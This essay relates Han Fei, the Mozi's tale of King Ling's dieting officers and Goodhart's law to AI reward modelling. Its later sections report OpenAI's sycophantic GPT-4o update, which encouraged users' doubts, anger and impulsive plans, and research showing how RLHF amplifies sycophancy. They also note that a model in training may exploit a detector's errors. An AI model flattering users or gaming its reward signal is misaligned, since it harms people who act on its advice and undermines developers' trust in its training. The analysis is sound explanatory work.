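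Scholars disagree about what sort of ruler could follow Han Fei's advice. Hsiao Kung-chuan, a historian of Chinese political thought whom Pines quotes, thought it called for a man of unusual talent and wisdom who could see through every villain and never give in to his own tastes. Han Fei himself says he is writing for average rulers, since great sages and great tyrants each appear only once in a thousand generations. A. C. Graham, at the other extreme from Hsiao, wrote that the ruler has no functions beyond those of "an elementary computer". This ruler checks results against names and gives out what is due, while his ministers have the ideas and do the work. Graham wondered whether the ministers were the ones who really ruled.

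Pines goes further and argues that Han Fei wanted something like this. The ruler's office was to hold all power, but the man who held it was to have almost no personal influence, so that a mediocre king could do little damage. Yet that leaves the state to the ministers Han Fei has taught the king to fear. In a few chapters, Han Fei does say that there are loyal ministers who understand the techniques of government, and he urges the ruler to give them great authority. Pines suggests that these chapters may be Han Fei's late reflections on the weaknesses of his own theory, though he admits that nobody can prove when Han Fei wrote them.

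The danger may also have been smaller than Han Fei suggests. According to figures that Pines cites, subordinates murdered only six rulers in the Warring States period, from 453 to 221 BCE, compared with well over fifty in the three centuries before. For a century and a half after 386 BCE, ministers seized power only in Yan, under Zizhi, and in minor states such as Song. Zizhi is therefore Han Fei's best example of a minister who feigned his way to a throne, and one of the few he could have found in his own age. Pines thinks that Han Fei may have exaggerated the threat to frighten rulers into trusting him.

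If so, he was asking for an exception to his own rule. Pines notes that Han Fei never explains how the loyal experts he recommends would overcome the selfishness he finds in everyone else. A king who had learned the lesson of Yan would have to suspect them too, since Zizhi had also presented himself as wanting nothing for himself.

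## Whether the story is an example of Goodhart's law

The king of Yan's test of modesty was a promise to refuse the throne, which an ambitious man had every reason to make. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. A government may notice that two economic quantities move together and try to control one by acting on the other. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his warning that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

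*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the more familiar version of Goodhart's law, about a measure that becomes a target, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who published it in 1997. This version applies well beyond economics. For example, a school that judges its teachers by test scores may get higher scores without more learning.

In both forms of Goodhart's law, people use one thing to judge or control another, so whether the law applies to King Ling depends on what a slender waist was supposed to indicate. No named author seems to have published a comparison between his court and Goodhart's law, though there may well be one in Chinese, so this section relies on the story itself.

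### A goal that leaves something out

In the *Mozi*, King Ling likes the look of slender waists on his officers, as another king might like a certain colour of robe. He does not treat slenderness as a sign of some other quality, so when the officers diet, he gets what he wants and no measure has failed.

The harm was to the officials' strength, which the king's taste did not take into account. The *Mozi* does not mention their work, but men who needed a wall to stand up probably did little of it. The king spent his reign invading his neighbours, so he presumably also wanted capable officers.

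King Ling's goal was incomplete, while the king of Yan relied on a bad proxy, so they needed different remedies. The king of Yan needed a better test of modesty. King Ling needed to reward good work too, or keep his preference for slender waists to himself, and measuring waists more accurately would not have helped him.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses the word "proxy" for two different things. A "subset proxy" covers only some of the things a person cares about, and a "correlated proxy" is something the person does not care about but expects to vary with something he does care about. King Ling's taste for slender waists is a subset proxy for everything he wanted from his officers. Anyone who uses "proxy" this broadly can call the story an example of Goodhart's law, but the law's popular wording, which is about measures, does not fit the story well.

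Neth examines a theorem by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that explains why incomplete goals can do so much damage. The theorem assumes that resources are limited, so more of one good thing means less of another, and that someone maximises a target that covers only some of these things. Everything outside the target then falls to its lowest possible level, because otherwise he could give up more of it to push the target higher. King Ling's officers traded their strength for slender waists in this way, until they had about enough left to appear at court.

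The theorem does not prove that the outcome is worse than the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, someone values happiness and beauty equally but pursues only happiness, and ends with a total value of about 4.25. This is a large loss if they began with three units of each but a small gain if they began with two, so the damage depends on how much value there was at the start and how far that value could fall.

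### An example with numbers

The scores below are invented, on the assumption that King Ling values slimness and work equally and that his officers eat three meals a day if he rewards nothing.

| Meals a day | Slimness | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |

If the king rewards slimness alone, his officers go down to one meal a day. He gets the slimmest court available, but the total for slimness and work is 19, which is worse than the 20 he would have had with no reward. He does best when they eat two meals, for a total of 23. Giving up one meal adds four points of slimness and loses one point of work, but giving up another adds the same four points and loses eight points of work.

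A king who watched the results as they came in would be misled. At first his officers look better and work almost as well, so he has good reason to encourage them. He cannot tell from their waists that the next meal they skip will ruin their work.

The comparison with no reward depends on the numbers. If the king values slimness a quarter more than the table assumes, one meal scores higher than three (23.5 against 22.5), although two meals still score highest, at 26.5. If he values slimness three times as much as work, one meal becomes the best choice. He would then have no reason to regret his taste, though his officers and the people of Chu might.

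### If the waist were a sign of self-discipline

The story would be a proper case of Goodhart's law if King Ling liked slender waists for what he thought they revealed. He might believe, for example, that a man who controls his appetite will also control his temper and not steal from the treasury. None of the ancient versions suggests this, but the variation is useful because judging men by their waists could then go wrong in all four of the ways that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish.

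"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls the simplest variant regressional. A measure usually mixes the thing wanted with some noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing a lot of noise. Some men are thin because they are disciplined, and others because they are ill or have small frames. If the king promotes the thinnest man in Chu, he will probably get someone with a fair amount of discipline and an unusual body. This happens with any inexact measure, even if nobody knows what the king is looking for.

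In the extremal variant, a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down in extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so its readings no longer match the damage as they usually do. Similarly, a slimmer waist may go with restraint and good health among well-fed officers, but it goes with weakness among men who eat once a day. This variant is the closest to the original story. The table shows the same pattern, since slimness and total value rise together at first and then diverge.

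The causal variant of Goodhart's law arises when the ruler himself interferes with the measure. A teacher who changes pupils' marks raises their scores without teaching them anything. King Ling could similarly shrink every waist by cutting the palace rations, but a slender waist would then no longer show self-control.

The remaining variant, adversarial, involves other people with aims of their own. The standard example is a story about colonial India, where British officials supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. At King Ling's court, an ambitious officer would diet to win a post. The king would be partly right about him, since living on one meal a day takes self-discipline. The officer's waist would be a better sign than Zizhi's promise, though it would not show whether he could control himself when he had nothing to gain.

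Whether breathing out before tying the belt counts as cheating depends on what the king wants. If he wants men who are actually thin, or disciplined, an officer who breathes out improves only the measurement. Manheim and Garrabrant would class this as metric manipulation by the person being inspected. If the king only wants to see narrow waists at court, which is the reading that better fits the *Mozi*, breathing out is no more a cheat than wearing a corset, because it gives him the sight he enjoys.

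### Other court stories and AI

The closest modern comparisons use other Chinese material. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) discusses the *Shiji* story of Zhao Gao, the chancellor of Qin, who brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed to win his favour, some kept silent and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted. Niu compares him to a reward model, the part of an AI training system that scores answers in place of a human judge. Niu argues that in both cases, people or machines learn that agreement is rewarded more than truth.

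Zhao Gao's test resembles the rating of AI answers in its incentive, but less closely in its purpose. He knew he was looking at a deer and was testing obedience, whereas people who rate AI answers usually want true ones. His test is still a clearer example of Goodhart's law than anything at King Ling's court. It worked once, when officials did not yet know they would be punished for answering honestly. After the prosecutions, even his enemies would have called the deer a horse, so he could have learned nothing about their loyalty from the answer.

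### The sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or good judgment. The model encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

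According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains a model by giving it prompts, rating its responses with a combination of reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made other changes, such as to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

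The invented scores for King Ling's officers show how a small change of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose the king rewards both slimness and work. If slimness counts anywhere from a quarter as much as work to twice as much, the officers earn the most reward by eating two meals. If it counts slightly more than twice as much, they earn the most by eating one, and their work score falls from 9 to 1. OpenAI did not give figures for how much each of its changes contributed, so we cannot tell whether the shift in GPT-4o was this abrupt.

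A thumbs-up is partly a proxy and partly an incomplete goal. OpenAI wants users to like the answers, just as King Ling wanted thin officers, so in part it was rewarding something it valued. But it also treats a thumbs-down as evidence that an answer is flawed, which is poor evidence when a user dislikes an answer because it is true.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. A small number of trial users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The trial relied on the same sort of approval as the new reward signal, so it was badly suited to finding the problem. Inspections by King Ling could have had the same weakness, because he liked slender waists.

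### How human preferences become sycophancy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mechanism mathematically. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones they prefer. Then developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point.

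In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to one. As an invented example, suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time and corrects him the rest of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. Agreement rises to about 64% when β is 1 and about 83% when β is 2. A model that never agreed with the mistake before training would not change, because its probability of agreeing would stay at zero.

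The extra point for agreement comes from the raters who compare the answers, particularly when one answer endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They may choose the endorsement because it seems kinder or because they share the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues tested how common this is using factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief or challenge. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it where correction scored higher.

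On most of the questions, the truthful answer earned the higher reward, so optimising harder for the reward helped. The share in ordinary use may differ from 30–40%, because the researchers told the model to agree or to correct when they generated the answers for scoring.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects what people prefer rather than a failure to learn their preferences. For raters who enjoy agreement, the outcome resembles the story in the *Mozi* because they get what they like. Goodhart's law better describes the outcome for developers, who use the ratings as a proxy for good answers.

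As a remedy, the three researchers propose reducing the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. In the story of King Ling, this would correspond to adding the missing item to the king's goal. But the correction requires a reliable way of detecting agreement, which people often express indirectly. A model under training may also exploit the detector's errors.

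### Courtiers and trained models

King Ling's officers chose to please him and could stop when he died. Training, by contrast, changes the model itself, making some answers more likely and others less likely. The mathematics of RLHF does not require the model to know who is rating it or to want their approval. The resulting tendency also remains when new people use the model.

A closer parallel would be a king who never mentions waists but always promotes the thinner of two candidates. After some years his court would be thin, even though nobody had dieted. Han Fei's advice to hide one's likes would not protect this king, because his choices alone would produce the result.

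The harm also falls on different people. King Ling's officers suffered for their efforts to please him, which might have made some of them stop. When a model agrees with a user, any harm from its bad advice falls on the person who acts on it, not on the model.

Han Fei's advice is more useful to someone using a finished model. In *Han Fei AI Mastery*, a set of slides on working with AI, Fukumoto (2026) recommends that users ask "Which do you recommend?" without first mentioning the option they favour. He also suggests asking the question again from the opposite side, and starting a new conversation before an important decision so that the model has less context to draw on. He thinks AI flattery is harder to spot than human flattery because there is no self-interest behind it to look for.

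Han Fei's advice to hide one's preferences should help users, since a model cannot endorse an opinion that it has no sign of. But people reveal their opinions in small ways. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a user who reveals his view of climate change by asking why "so-called experts" lie about it. Developers cannot follow the advice at all while they train a model on human preferences, because they need raters to show which answers they like.
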